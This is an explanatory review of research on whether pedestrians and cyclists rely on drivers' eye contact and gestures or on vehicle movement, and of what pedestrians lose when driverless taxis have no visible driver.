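# Driver presence and human cues in the transition to driverless cars

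## What does a driver tell people outside the car?

A driverless car uses software and sensors to drive with no human driver on board. Driverless taxis now carry the public in parts of the United States and China. They share the street with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars, who learned their habits around vehicles with a person at the wheel. Some of what these people know about an approaching car comes from how it moves, and some comes, or seems to come, from its driver. Researchers have argued since the mid-2010s about how much losing the driver's cues matters and whether anything should replace them.

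### Five inferences at one crossing

A woman waits at a marked crossing on a city street with no traffic lights. A car is coming at 25 miles an hour, about eleven metres a second, and she has to decide whether to step out. She might infer five things about the car, each from different evidence.

| What she infers | What the driver's body can add | What the car's movement can add |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in the car | A head and shoulders behind the glass | Nothing, now that some cars drive empty |
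| That person is driving | A seat at the wheel, hands on it, arms that turn as the car turns | Nothing |
| The driver is attentive | Head up, eyes on the road, no phone in the hand | A little: a steady line, or a drifting one |
| The driver has seen her | A face turned towards her, eye contact, a nod | Slowing that starts early and has no other obvious cause |
| The car will yield (slow or stop so that she can go first) | A wave to go ahead | Braking, or a stop well short of the crossing; against it, steady speed or creeping forward |

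As long as every car had a driver, nobody needed to separate having a person in the car from having a person driving it, because a car in traffic had both. Watching the road, noticing a pedestrian and stopping for her have never followed from one another as reliably. A driver can watch the road ahead carefully and still miss a pedestrian beside a parked van. He can also look straight at her and drive on. And a car can stop short of the crossing when its driver has noticed only the brake lights in front of him.

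Her safety depends only on the last row. The other four matter because they help her predict it, especially when she cannot yet do so from the car's movement. The car may still be too far away to have started braking, though she may not be able to see a driver at that distance either. Or it may be slowing, but she cannot tell whether it is slowing for her or for something else, such as a side street or a parking space.

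The middle column of the table lists driver cues, meaning anything that a person outside can learn from the driver's body. The right-hand column lists motion cues, the information in the vehicle's movement. An explicit signal is an act or device meant to communicate, such as a hand gesture, a horn, flashed headlights or a display. These categories overlap, so a wave is both a driver cue and an explicit signal. A driver who turns his head towards the crossing may only be checking it, but a pedestrian still learns something from the movement. A horn works without a visible driver, so a driverless car can keep it, and designers have proposed external interfaces (lights, text, projections) to convey some of what the driver's body used to show.

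Specialists broadly agree that pedestrians rely mainly on how a car moves. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 620 publications on the subject, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) name slowing, stopping and edging forward as pedestrians' primary source of information in present traffic, a finding they take from earlier studies rather than their own analysis. They say that losing the driver removes eye contact, gestures and other social signals that support familiarity, acceptance and trust. This differs from being unable to tell whether a car will stop, though the two could easily feel alike to someone at the kerb.

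*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) also treats movement as the main cue. It cites Dey and Terken's argument that pedestrians look for eye contact only as confirmation, when a car does something they did not expect. If that is right, the driver's face (the fourth row of the table) is a fallback for when the car's movement (the fifth row) is confusing. Pedestrians would then rarely use driver cues in routine crossings, but the cues would be valuable in awkward ones.

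Drivers also use these cues with one another. In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed driverless taxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla stuck on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept inching forward while the Tesla reversed to make room, went forward again, and failed to clear the jam. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 wrote in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that human drivers would have resolved this quickly with eye contact, a gesture or tacit understanding. That is a reporter's guess, and human drivers get stuck on narrow streets too. But the cars gave very clear motion cues by creeping forward and backing up, and those cues did not settle who should go first.

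### Looking to see and looking to be seen

Eye contact gets more attention than any other driver cue. The U.S. Department of Transportation recommends that pedestrians seek it to confirm that drivers have seen them. AlAdawy and colleagues point out that the phrase "eye contact" covers two acts with different aims. Pedestrians look to see where the driver's attention is, and they also look to be seen, so that the driver knows they are there and mean to cross.

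A pedestrian and a driver can each see the other's face without being seen in return. If the sky reflects off the windscreen, the pedestrian cannot see the driver, but he can still see her face and may brake. If he is checking his mirror, she may see his eyes clearly, but he doesn't see her looking. Eye contact in the strict sense requires each to see, at the same time, that the other is looking. She has good grounds to infer that he has seen her only when this happens, and it still does not commit him to stopping.

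Drivers do seem to respond when pedestrians look at them in order to be seen. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a 2015 field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, in which a pedestrian at a crosswalk either met the eyes of approaching drivers or looked at a point above their heads. A significantly larger share of drivers stopped when the pedestrian met their eyes. This shows how a pedestrian's gaze affects drivers, but it doesn't show whether the pedestrian learned anything from the driver's face, so people who cite it as proof that pedestrians need to see drivers overstate the finding.

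Survey answers make the distinction even less clear. When AlAdawy and colleagues asked 357 people online whether they try to make eye contact with the driver at a crosswalk without traffic lights, 235 (66%) said yes. They could have meant either act, and may not have known which. The researchers suspect that people explain their crossings afterwards. For example, a pedestrian looks towards the windscreen, the car slows, and she concludes that her look made it slow, though it might have slowed anyway.

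A pedestrian who looks at a driverless car to see the driver's face will find none. It is less obvious what happens when she looks in order to be seen. The car's cameras may well pick her up, but its software may or may not take account of which way she is facing. Unless the car has a display for the purpose, she can learn that it has detected her only from what it does next.

### From a human driver to an empty seat

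SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. For someone at the kerb, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driving seat is the driver, even if they only supervise for long stretches while the car steers and brakes. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, drives whenever it is engaged. A Level 3 system needs a person who can take over on request. A Level 4 system can drive without one under set conditions, such as in a mapped area or fair weather, and a Level 5 system would not need those conditions.

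Level 4 is the highest level in use today, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. They add that a human may supervise a Level 4 car during development and testing. So the level describes what the system can do and leaves open who, if anyone, is sitting at the wheel. What a pedestrian can see changes in three stages:

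1. A human drives.
2. A person sits in the driving seat while an ADS drives.
3. The driving seat is empty, or the car has none.

When a human is driving, the five inferences go together about as reliably as they ever have. The woman at the crossing can make the first two without effort, and if she can see the driver's head, she has some evidence for the third and fourth.

The second stage is the confusing one because it looks exactly like the first. The person in the driver's seat may be a safety driver supervising an ADS during testing, or the owner of a Level 3 car who has handed over the driving for a few miles. Either way, that person is not driving. Whether the driver is attentive is now two questions, one about the person and one about the system, and driver cues give information only about the person. Suppose the safety driver is looking down at a screen. The woman concludes that nobody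 has noticed her and loses a little time waiting, although the ADS may have been tracking her for several seconds and may already be braking. If he instead looks up, meets her eye and nods, he has seen her, but he is not controlling the speed. His nod is no reason to step out unless he brakes or the ADS was going to yield anyway.

A team led by Lundgren, whose work AlAdawy and colleagues summarise, fitted a dummy steering wheel to a right-hand-drive car and hid the real one from pedestrians, so that the person who appeared to be driving had no control over the car.

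Even investigators with a written report have to work out who was driving. Teoh and colleagues examined 977 separate incidents that companies running Level 4 vehicles had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They read the narrative of each incident to learn whether the automation was operating just before impact. In 107 cases (11%), a human had been driving manually. They counted the automation as operating if a supervisor took control only to avoid an imminent crash. Control can pass from software to a person within a second or so, and a bystander has very little chance of noticing.

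The stages don't follow a fixed schedule and can overlap, so residents of one city may meet cars at all three on the same walk. In November 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running taxis with no one in the driver's seat on city streets while it tested on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). California had barred its driverless cars from freeways that month. In Zagreb the Chinese company Pony.ai opened a ride-hailing service in April 2026 and by September was carrying invited passengers in fully driverless cars, according to its third-quarter results (Pony AI, 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*).

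At the third stage, the driver's seat may disappear. Waymo has relied on retrofitted cars that keep their steering wheel and brakes, while Amazon's Zoox uses toaster-shaped shuttles without driver controls (Inland News Today, *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Tesla's two-seat Cybercab also has no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal (Xinhua, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*, 2026).

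Driverless cars are now common in some cities. Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua), and it has roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Zoox announced paid rides in Las Vegas from August 2026 (Reuters, *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*, 2026). Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, and riders had logged 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Among the Chinese operators, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October (虎嗅网, *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正*, 2026).

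A driverless car may still carry a rider. Waymo describes its service as "rider only", meaning that no human driver sits in the driver's seat, but Teoh and colleagues avoid the phrase because in many cases there is no rider either. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Judging by distance, there are roughly even odds that a Waymo a pedestrian meets there has a person in it, and that person will not be driving. A head behind the glass used to show both that someone was in the car and that someone was driving it. Now it shows only that someone is in the car, and in a Cybercab that person may be a rider in the left-hand seat, where an American driver would normally sit.

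An attentive human may also be working remotely. Waymo keeps remote staff who can help a vehicle in difficulty, and Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for such help in California in the same quarter, about five for every thousand miles driven. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher and one of AlAdawy's co-authors, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous, because so much human work goes on behind the scenes. The woman at the crossing cannot see any of these people or find out whether one of them is watching her through the car's cameras.

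## Can pedestrians see the driver in time?

A driver's face is useful to a pedestrian only if she can make it out while she still has time to act. The most direct evidence on how far away people can make out a driver's face comes from two online experiments by AlAdawy and colleagues, each with 180 people.

### What people saw through the windscreen

The researchers photographed a Lincoln MKZ from adult eye height at 5-metre intervals, from 5 to 30 metres away, in nine kinds of light: sunshine and sunset (each from the left and the right), overhead sun, shadow, tree shadow, glare and night. The driver was looking ahead, looking at the camera, or absent. Each participant judged twelve pictures, all in the same light, so only 20 people in each experiment saw each lighting condition.

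In the first experiment, people said whether there was a driver in the car or answered "can't see", which made up 1,530 of the 2,148 answers (71%). In the second, people said whether the driver's eyes were on the road or on the camera, and 87% of 2,136 answers were "can't see". When people gave a definite answer, they were right 80% of the time about the driver's presence and 60% of the time about gaze. Guessing would have scored 50% on either question, so definite answers about gaze were only slightly better than chance. Of all answers, including "can't see", about 23% were correct about presence and about 7% about gaze.

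When asked about the driver's presence, about 60% of answers were "can't see" at 10 metres and 90% at 25 metres. Gaze was harder to read, with 60% unable to see it at 5 metres and 91% at 15. The overall figures of 71% for presence and 87% for gaze depend on the choice of pictures, since sunset, glare and night made up four of the nine conditions and real streets have a different mix. The pattern by distance depends less on that choice, because "can't see" was the most common answer beyond 5 metres in every kind of light.

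The task also changed some people's minds about whether pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact with the driver. Beforehand, 282 of 357 people (79%) believed they can, and afterwards 190 (53%) did. 104 people switched from yes to no, and 12 switched from no to yes. More than half still believed it, even though most people had failed on most of the dozen pictures. They may have had closer cars in mind, or thought that a photograph is a poor substitute for being on the street.

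Participants looked at still, flat images on their own screens, whereas on a street the driver's head and the reflections on the glass move as the car approaches. Hessels and Fang (2026), in *A visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics*, warn that people can judge gaze very differently in a flat image than in a physical face. On the other hand, the participants knew which car to look at and what to look for, and they did not have to cross a road.

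A rough calculation suggests that real-life viewing would help pedestrians see the driver more than it would help them read the driver's eyes. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*, a review of research on looking at faces, cites a threshold of around 30 seconds of arc for detecting a shift in a live person's gaze. At 15 metres, that is an iris movement of just over 2 millimetres. A driver's irises move by about that much if he keeps his head still and moves his eyes from the road to a pedestrian 3 metres to the side. So 15 metres is roughly the limit for detecting the movement with good eyesight and no glass in the way. At 30 metres, his irises would move about 1.2 millimetres, and the pedestrian would need a movement of more than 4 millimetres to detect it. A head at 30 metres is still many times larger than the finest detail that normal vision can resolve, so if the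 pedestrian cannot see a driver there, the cause is probably the light and the glass.

Drivers usually turn their heads as well as their eyes, and a turned head is visible from further away. *Dual-Route Model of the Effect of Head Orientation on Perceived Gaze Direction* describes head orientation as a useful default cue when distance or strong overhead light hides the eyes. Participants in AlAdawy's second experiment answered a question specifically about the eyes, so someone who could make out only the angle of the head might reasonably have answered "can't see". The 91% at 15 metres may therefore understate what a pedestrian can learn from the driver's body.

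A pedestrian may also wrongly believe that a driver is looking at her. According to Hessels and Fang, people feel looked at when a gaze falls anywhere within a cone about 4 to 9 degrees wide. At 15 metres the cone is between 1 and 2.4 metres across, so the driver could be looking at a lamp post or another pedestrian beside her. They add that people who are unsure tend to assume that they are being looked at. A pedestrian is therefore more likely to imagine eye contact than to miss it at the distances where a driver's eyes are hardest to read, and imagining it is the more dangerous mistake.

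### How many seconds that leaves

The table compares a car that stays at the example's speed of 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) with one that brakes firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, and stops at the crossing.

| Distance from the crossing | Time to arrive at a steady 25 mph | Time to arrive if braking to a stop | Speed of the braking car at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.7 s | 4.5 s | 25 mph (not yet braking) |
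| 15 m | 1.3 s | 3.2 s | 21 mph |
| 10 m | 0.9 s | 2.6 s | 17 mph |
| 5 m | 0.4 s | 1.8 s | 12 mph |

If a car keeps its speed, eye contact comes too late to be of much use. Pedestrians in a street study published by the US National Academies walked at a median of 1.44 metres a second. At that pace, the woman needs 2.4 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. When the car is 15 metres away, it will reach her in 1.3 seconds, so she cannot cross ahead of it whatever she sees in the driver's face.

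Knowing that he has just noticed her would not help her much either. If he takes a second to react, he has less than 4 metres left, and no car can stop from 25 mph in that distance. At 30 metres she could just clear the lane if she set off at once, but over 90% of people in the photograph experiment could not see a driver at all at that range. Seeing him look at a phone, for instance, could still warn her to stay back, but she can already tell that she should from the car not slowing.

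A yielding car gives the pedestrian more time to see the driver. It takes 3.2 seconds to cover its last 15 metres, more than twice as long as the car that keeps its speed. Once it stops, the driver may be only a few metres from her for as long as he waits. People in the photograph experiment did best at this range, although most still could not read the driver's gaze at 5 metres.

Real drivers often brake more gently than assumed in the table. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) reports the speeds of 283 drivers at a zebra crossing. Those who met pedestrians were travelling at an average of 8 metres a second when they began slowing, about 43 metres away, and had slowed to 1.3 metres a second at 7.6 metres. If they slowed evenly, this took between seven and eight seconds, about three of them within 15 metres of the crossing. Drivers also slowed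 when there were no pedestrians, from 8.5 to 5.3 metres a second, so a steady approach speed is a poor assumption at a crossing like this one.

### Have 99% of pedestrians already set off?

AlAdawy and colleagues also make claims that go beyond what their photographs show. They write that when a car is traveling at 25 mph, more than 99% of pedestrians would have begun to cross before they could see the driver or the driver's gaze. They conclude that in most encounters pedestrians decide based solely on the car's movement.

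The photographs alone cannot support a figure like that, because nobody in the experiment crossed a road. For crossing behaviour, the paper cites *Exploration of Pedestrian Gap-Acceptance Behavior at Selected Locations* (Brewer, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2006), which used data from the same street study as the walking speeds above. A gap is the time between one vehicle and the next reaching the crosswalk. On the 11 approaches with enough data, the gap that 85% of pedestrians would accept ranged from 5.3 to 9.4 seconds.

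The National Academies report gives the curve behind such figures, fitted to 512 pedestrians at all the sites together. The share who accept a gap of *x* seconds is

1 / (1 + e^(6.2064 − 0.9420*x*))

Half of pedestrians accept a gap of 6.6 seconds. Based on the times in the table, about 2.5% would accept 2.7 seconds (a car 30 metres away at 25 mph) and about 0.7% would accept 1.3 seconds (a car 15 metres away). So "more than 99%" is right for the 15 metres at which pedestrians can read a driver's gaze, but the figure for the 30 metres at which they can see a driver at all is slightly lower, nearer 97.5%.

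A larger problem is that the curve shows only how many people are willing to step out in front of a car that close, not that everyone else set off earlier. Many of the others will have rejected the gap and are still on the kerb, waiting for the car to pass or slow down. They are the people most likely to be looking at the driver, but under the claim, they would already be crossing.

The claim also holds only if the car keeps its speed, although the paper's stated subject is encounters in which a vehicle is slowing for a pedestrian. In the street study, more than 60% of drivers yielded at each type of crossing tested on roads with a 25 mph limit. These crossings had special signs, flags, markings or refuge islands, so drivers may yield less often at ordinary ones.

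Some of the same MIT researchers have published evidence against the constant-speed assumption. In *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, Terwilliger, Glazer and colleagues (2019) studied 284 crossings in video recorded from cars around Boston. In 34% of them, the driver slowed so much that the car's time to arrival (its distance divided by its speed) went up before the pedestrian stepped in front of it.

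This is a demanding test. If a car brakes evenly and stops exactly at the pedestrian's path, its time to arrival falls until it stops. If it stops 4 metres short, the time rises only over the last 4 metres it travels. Many drivers who yielded smoothly would therefore not count towards the 34%, and the share who slowed at all was probably higher. However, the sample includes no pedestrians who decided against crossing.

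People waiting for a car to yield may not set off until it is very close. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed videos of an approaching car to young adults in China, who pressed a key when they would start to cross. The road had no crosswalk or traffic lights. In some videos the car braked from 50 km/h and stopped 4 metres from the viewer. In over 90% of these trials, people set off in front of the car when it had stopped or nearly stopped, at an average distance of 7.3 metres. In 92% of the trials where the car did not yield, they waited until it had passed. Pressing a key is different from stepping into a road, but the result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that almost everyone has set off before the car is within 30 metres.

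*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reproduces human data in which people started crossing sooner when a car at the same initial speed began braking earlier and stopped further away. A driver may therefore persuade pedestrians to cross by braking before they can see his face.

The 99% claim is about right for people who cross in a gap ahead of a car that keeps going. It is wrong for people who wait until a car has almost stopped, because they can often see the driver before they step out. By then they have already learned most of what they need from the car's braking, and they may not use the driver's face at all.

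### Cyclists and a car with an empty seat

Photographs can test what people see when asked, but not whether they would look unprompted. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, tested both with 37 cyclists on a university campus in Delft, the Netherlands. Each cyclist wore eye-tracking glasses and passed a grey Toyota Yaris eight times. On half the passes, the driver wore a costume that made him look like an empty seat. On the others, he sat in plain view with his hands at the top of the wheel and looked at the cyclist.

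For the first four passes, the researchers told riders only to cycle as usual. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 37 riders (30%) mentioned that the car had sometimes had no driver. Another 19 spoke of a driver or a person in the car without mentioning that anyone was missing, and 7 did not mention a driver. One rider realised only while passing the car, and turned to look again out of curiosity. Others could have noticed the empty seat without mentioning it, though a missing driver seems an odd thing to leave out.

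The researchers then explained that the car sometimes drove itself, and asked riders to call out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as soon as they could tell. To stop riders from staring at the car the whole way, the researchers also had them read two letters from a sign about 23 metres before they passed the car. Riders were right on 127 of 136 passes (93%), and six people made all nine mistakes. Riders missed a visible driver five times and reported a driver in the "empty" car four times, so they weren't favouring one answer when in doubt.

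Eye tracking showed that, in the ten seconds before passing the car, riders spent 27% of the time looking at it when they had no instructions, and 45% in the later session, when they were searching for a driver. The difference was greatest when the car was 5 to 10 metres away, where the share rose from 25.5% to 65%. Uninstructed riders looked at the road in front of the car when it was more than 15 metres away, and at the car, including the windscreen, when it was nearer. When searching, riders fixed on the driver's position within about 15 metres of the car. They also slowed down slightly more than in the first session, perhaps to give themselves time.

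Berge and colleagues don't report the distance at which riders called out their answers, so the 93% cannot be compared directly with the photograph results at 10 or 25 metres. The gaze data suggest that riders did much of their searching within 15 metres, where people judging photographs also began to see drivers. The conditions were also easy. The car approached at about 10 km/h, less than a third of the speed in the crossing example, and stopped 1.5 metres from the cycle path. The researchers had fenced off the route from other traffic, and riders did the search task after four practice passes.

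People can usually tell whether a slow, close car has a driver if they are looking for one, but most of these cyclists had no reason to look. Pedestrians in a city with many driverless taxis have more reason to look than cyclists in Delft did in 2022, and may do so more often.

### Glass, sun and darkness

By day, a windscreen's backward slope makes it reflect some light from the sky towards people in front of the car, while the driver sits in a much darker cabin. A bright reflection can easily hide the driver's face. The reflection changes as the car moves, so a pedestrian may see the driver at 20 metres, lose sight of him at 15 and see him again at 8. At night there is less light to reflect, but the cabin is usually unlit and the headlamps shine in the pedestrian's eyes.

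Some of Berge's riders who could not see inside blamed dark glass or reflections. The experiment ran on weekends in November and December, and the researchers note that the low winter sun may have added glare. They did not compare results by weather or time of day, so the 93% is an average across different light conditions.

Tinting can hide a driver completely. Berge and colleagues list several experiments in which researchers made a car look driverless by tinting the windscreen or covering it with mirror film, without having to disguise the driver in a costume.

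Poor visibility makes it hard for pedestrians to tell an empty driver's seat from a driver they cannot see. In a 2020 experiment by Hensch and colleagues, described by Berge and colleagues, 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver. When the car did have a driver, only 52% recognised this, presumably because of glare. Some of those who were right about the empty car may simply have seen nobody behind the glass, and would have given the same answer if glare had hidden a driver.

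AlAdawy and colleagues infer that a driverless car can largely take part in traffic without pedestrians being directly aware that the driver is missing. This is plausible for a car passing at 25 mph, or for any car with a bright reflection on its glass. It is much less plausible for a car stopped a few metres away in the shade, where anyone who looks has a fair chance of seeing the empty seat.

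## Do pedestrians rely on eye contact and gestures when they cross?

Some researchers hold that pedestrians judge nearly every crossing by how the car moves, so they lose little when it has no driver. Others hold that when the car's movement leaves pedestrians in doubt, a driver's gaze changes how safe they feel and sometimes what they do. De Winter and Dodou (2022) review the case for each view in *External human–machine interfaces* and conclude that eye contact plays a role in traffic but isn't essential.

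Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The evidence that pedestrians rely on a vehicle's motion comes largely from watching people on streets. Much of the evidence that they rely on eye contact comes from experiments in which people look at a screen or wear a headset and report how safe they feel.

### How often do drivers signal?

In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2017), Dey and Terken coded video of pedestrians and drivers in busy traffic, where the two have to negotiate efficiently. They concluded that explicit signals were "rare to non-existent", that eye contact played no major role, and that how cars moved mattered more.

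For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2020), Lee, Madigan and colleagues counted signals from pedestrians and drivers at six places in three cities. None of the places had traffic lights, and the speed limit was 50 km/h (31 mph) on nearly all the roads. One observer followed a pedestrian from a few metres before the kerb to the far side, while another watched the driver. In 701 of the 989 observations, a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same space at about the same time.

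| Site | Interactions | Cars that slowed for the pedestrian | Drivers who gestured, of those with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, intersection | 200 | 30% | 3 of 138 |
| Athens, intersection | 211 | 17% | 5 of 168 |
| Munich, intersection | 107 | 21% | 5 of 50 |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 11% | 3 of 53 |
| Munich, jaywalking spot | 25 | 0% | no record |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 73% | 3 of 66 |

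Of the 475 drivers, 19 (4%) made a hand gesture, two flashed their headlights, and none sounded the horn. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. Drivers slowed much more often than they gestured, especially at the zebra crossing, where pedestrians had priority.

These counts don't include eye contact. The observers dropped that category after a pilot because they could not be certain when it occurred. They have no record of the driver's hands for 226 of the 701 interactions, so they may have missed some gestures. They also avoided rush hour, when there was too much going on to follow two people at once. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals on slower roads, at close range and in deadlocks.

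Drivers' gestures can be important even if they are rare. At a rate of 4% of encounters, a pedestrian who meets ten cars a day would see a driver gesture every two or three days. If drivers gesture mainly when it is unclear who should go first, those few gestures may resolve the uncertainty when the car's motion does not. The observers did not record how clear each situation was beforehand, so the counts don't show whether gestures had this effect.

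In a simulator experiment too, pedestrians' decisions depended mostly on how the car was moving. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises the experiment, which Kalantari and others ran in Leeds with 64 people in linked simulators. The researchers recorded whether the pedestrian or the driver went first. Pedestrians went first more often when the car would take longer to reach them and when the crossing was marked, and less often after a long wait.

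### What pedestrians remember using

At the three intersections, Lee's team also stopped 144 pedestrians who had just crossed and asked what they had used to judge that it was safe. People could choose any number of answers from two lists, one about the vehicle (such as its speed, distance or braking) and one about the driver (such as eye contact, a nod or a gesture). In Leeds and Athens, they chose a significantly larger share of the vehicle list than of the driver list. About half of them said they had used nothing about the driver.

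About half of the pedestrians, then, said they had used some cue. Across the three cities, 27% reported that the driver had returned their eye contact, and the same share said they had used eye contact to show they meant to cross. These shares are high for a cue that is said to play no major role.

Pedestrians who say they relied on eye contact may be wrong. AlAdawy and colleagues suspect that pedestrians think their own look made drivers stop when the drivers would have stopped anyway, and pedestrians can easily make a similar mistake about the driver's look. A driver who notices a pedestrian tends to turn his face towards her and brake. She sees the car slow, decides that it is safe, then glances at the windscreen and finds him looking at her. When an interviewer asks her a minute later, she may sincerely answer that they made eye contact and he let her go, even though she might have stepped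 out at the same moment if his face had been hidden.

Watching more crossings would not separate the effect of a driver's look from the effect of braking, because the two usually happen together. An experimenter has to change the driver's look while keeping the car's movement the same.

Pedestrians can also fail to report cues they used. Lee and colleagues note that their questionnaire captured only what people were conscious of considering. A pedestrian could register a driver's turned head, act on it and forget it before reaching the far kerb. Some of the half who reported using no cues from the driver may therefore have used them.

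### Same car, different look

*The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,835 people watched 13 animations twice each. The animations showed a small car approaching at 13 km/h (8 mph), as seen from the kerb. In eleven of them, the car began braking about 20 metres away, stopped for five seconds and drove off. In the other two, it drove past. Viewers held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

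In the experiment, the driver turned his head towards the viewer at different moments or not at all. He could not see whether the viewer was looking back, so the experiment tested the effect of a driver's look rather than mutual eye contact.

Viewers felt safer if the driver turned to look at them as the car slowed. When the car stopped, they were holding the key to show they felt safe in 50% of trials if he had turned towards them when braking began, and in 31% if he was still facing straight ahead. They also felt safer if he turned when braking began than if he had looked at them all along, so they seem to have responded to the change as well as to the look. If he turned away just as the car stopped, they felt less safe than if he had never looked at them.

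The car's movement had a stronger effect than the driver's gaze. His gaze made no difference when the car was more than about 25 metres away, and little difference if the car did not slow down. When the car drove off again, viewers began letting go of the key within about a third of a second, even if he was still looking at them.

Onkhar and colleagues also scored how well the key presses matched the danger, counting it as correct to press the key while the car braked or waited and to release it once the car drove off. The average score for the eleven videos in which the car yielded was 63%, and the standard deviation between videos was less than 2 percentage points. The driver's gaze therefore strongly affected how safe people felt at one moment, but only slightly affected how well they judged the whole encounter.

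The rise from 31% to 50% would probably be smaller on a street. The front of the car stopped about 12 metres from the viewer, and at about that distance people judging AlAdawy's photographs could rarely make out a real driver's gaze. The instructions also told viewers that some drivers would make eye contact, and every video was followed by a question about it. This may have led viewers to give eye contact more weight than a pedestrian would.

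Even with this prompting, viewers reported eye contact after 15 to 20% of the showings in which the driver never looked at them. Pedestrians who are asked without warning about a crossing they have already made are unlikely to be more accurate.

Feeling safer doesn't necessarily make people cross sooner. Onkhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Faas, Stange and Baumann in which 65 pedestrians felt safer in front of a car when its driver made eye contact than when he read a newspaper or the windows were blacked out. But they did not start crossing significantly earlier. In another experiment, by Rodríguez Palmeiro and others, 24 people made their decision at about the same moment whether the driver was attentive or distracted. Samples this small could easily miss a modest difference, but neither experiment showed signs of a large one.

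### A beam of light from the driver's eyes

In *Stopping by looking*, Mok, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2022) paired a driver with a pedestrian on the same virtual street. The 17 pairs wore eye-tracking headsets. The car drove itself, but in two of the three conditions the driver's gaze controlled whether it stopped, and a coloured beam showed the pedestrian where the driver was looking. In one of these conditions the car stopped if the driver looked at the pedestrian, and in the other it stopped if the driver looked away. Both participants knew which rule applied. In the third condition, the baseline, there was no beam and the car followed a program.

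With no other traffic, pedestrians held down a "safe to cross" button for 52% of the braking phase in the baseline. They held it for 85% when a beam pointing at them meant that the car would stop, and for 75% when a beam pointing away meant the same. The difference between the two rules was not statistically significant, so the beam helped about as much in either direction, as long as pedestrians knew what it meant. The benefit seems to have come from early notice of what the car would do, which many other signals could provide.

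The experiment is weak evidence that natural eye contact helps people cross, but better evidence of what they expect a look to mean. Fourteen of the 17 pedestrians liked the rule "look to stop" best, and none preferred the reverse. Under the reversed rule, pedestrians were supposed to wait when the beam was on them, but one wrote that they thought it was their turn to cross.

Virtual reality headsets may also change how people watch a car. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compares the same kind of crossing on a real road and in virtual reality. Pedestrians looked at the vehicle for longer in virtual reality, mostly after they had decided to cross and were walking. The difference was smaller before they decided, when a driver's look could still influence them.

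### Looking at drivers in car parks

Car parks are a good place to study eye contact, because cars move slowly, come from any direction and often have no clear priority. For a bachelor project at Delft, Hopmans, Wesdorp and colleagues fitted 43 people with eye-tracking glasses outside a supermarket and asked them to walk around as they normally would (*Visual scanning behaviour in a parking lot*). Usable recordings from 39 of them covered 380 encounters with moving cars or parked cars with their engines running.

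On average, about half of the looks the students coded went to the driver, 24% to the car's lights, 19% to its wheels and 6% to its licence plate. The students recorded eye contact 101 times, for about a third of a second on average, and 26 of the 39 people made it at least once. The natural rate may be higher, because in some of the encounters one of the students was driving and deliberately avoided eye contact. But the students found it hard to tell from the recordings whether a driver was looking back, so some of the 101 cases may have been one-sided.

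De Winter and Dodou describe a study in which 36 people wearing eye trackers in a parking garage often glanced at drivers, though they also looked at wheels and the backs of cars. They report a similar finding by Uttley and others, who saw pedestrians in a car park look at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers tended either to stop or to carry on when the pedestrian looked at them, and were more likely to slow down without stopping when the pedestrian didn't. Uttley's team took this slowing as hesitation and suggested that looking prompts the driver to make a clear decision. Pedestrians may also look less at a car that is already crawling.

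None of this work tracked both the driver's and the pedestrian's gaze. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact*, point out that tracking one person can show that she sought eye contact, but not that the other person returned it. They tracked both in an indoor test with 30 pedestrians and a stationary car, and counted eye contact when each looked within 4 degrees of the other's eyes. This method correctly identified which trials included eye contact and which did not. Because the participants were following instructions, the test shows that researchers can measure eye contact, but it does not show how often eye contact happens on a street.

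### Does a pedestrian's look make drivers stop?

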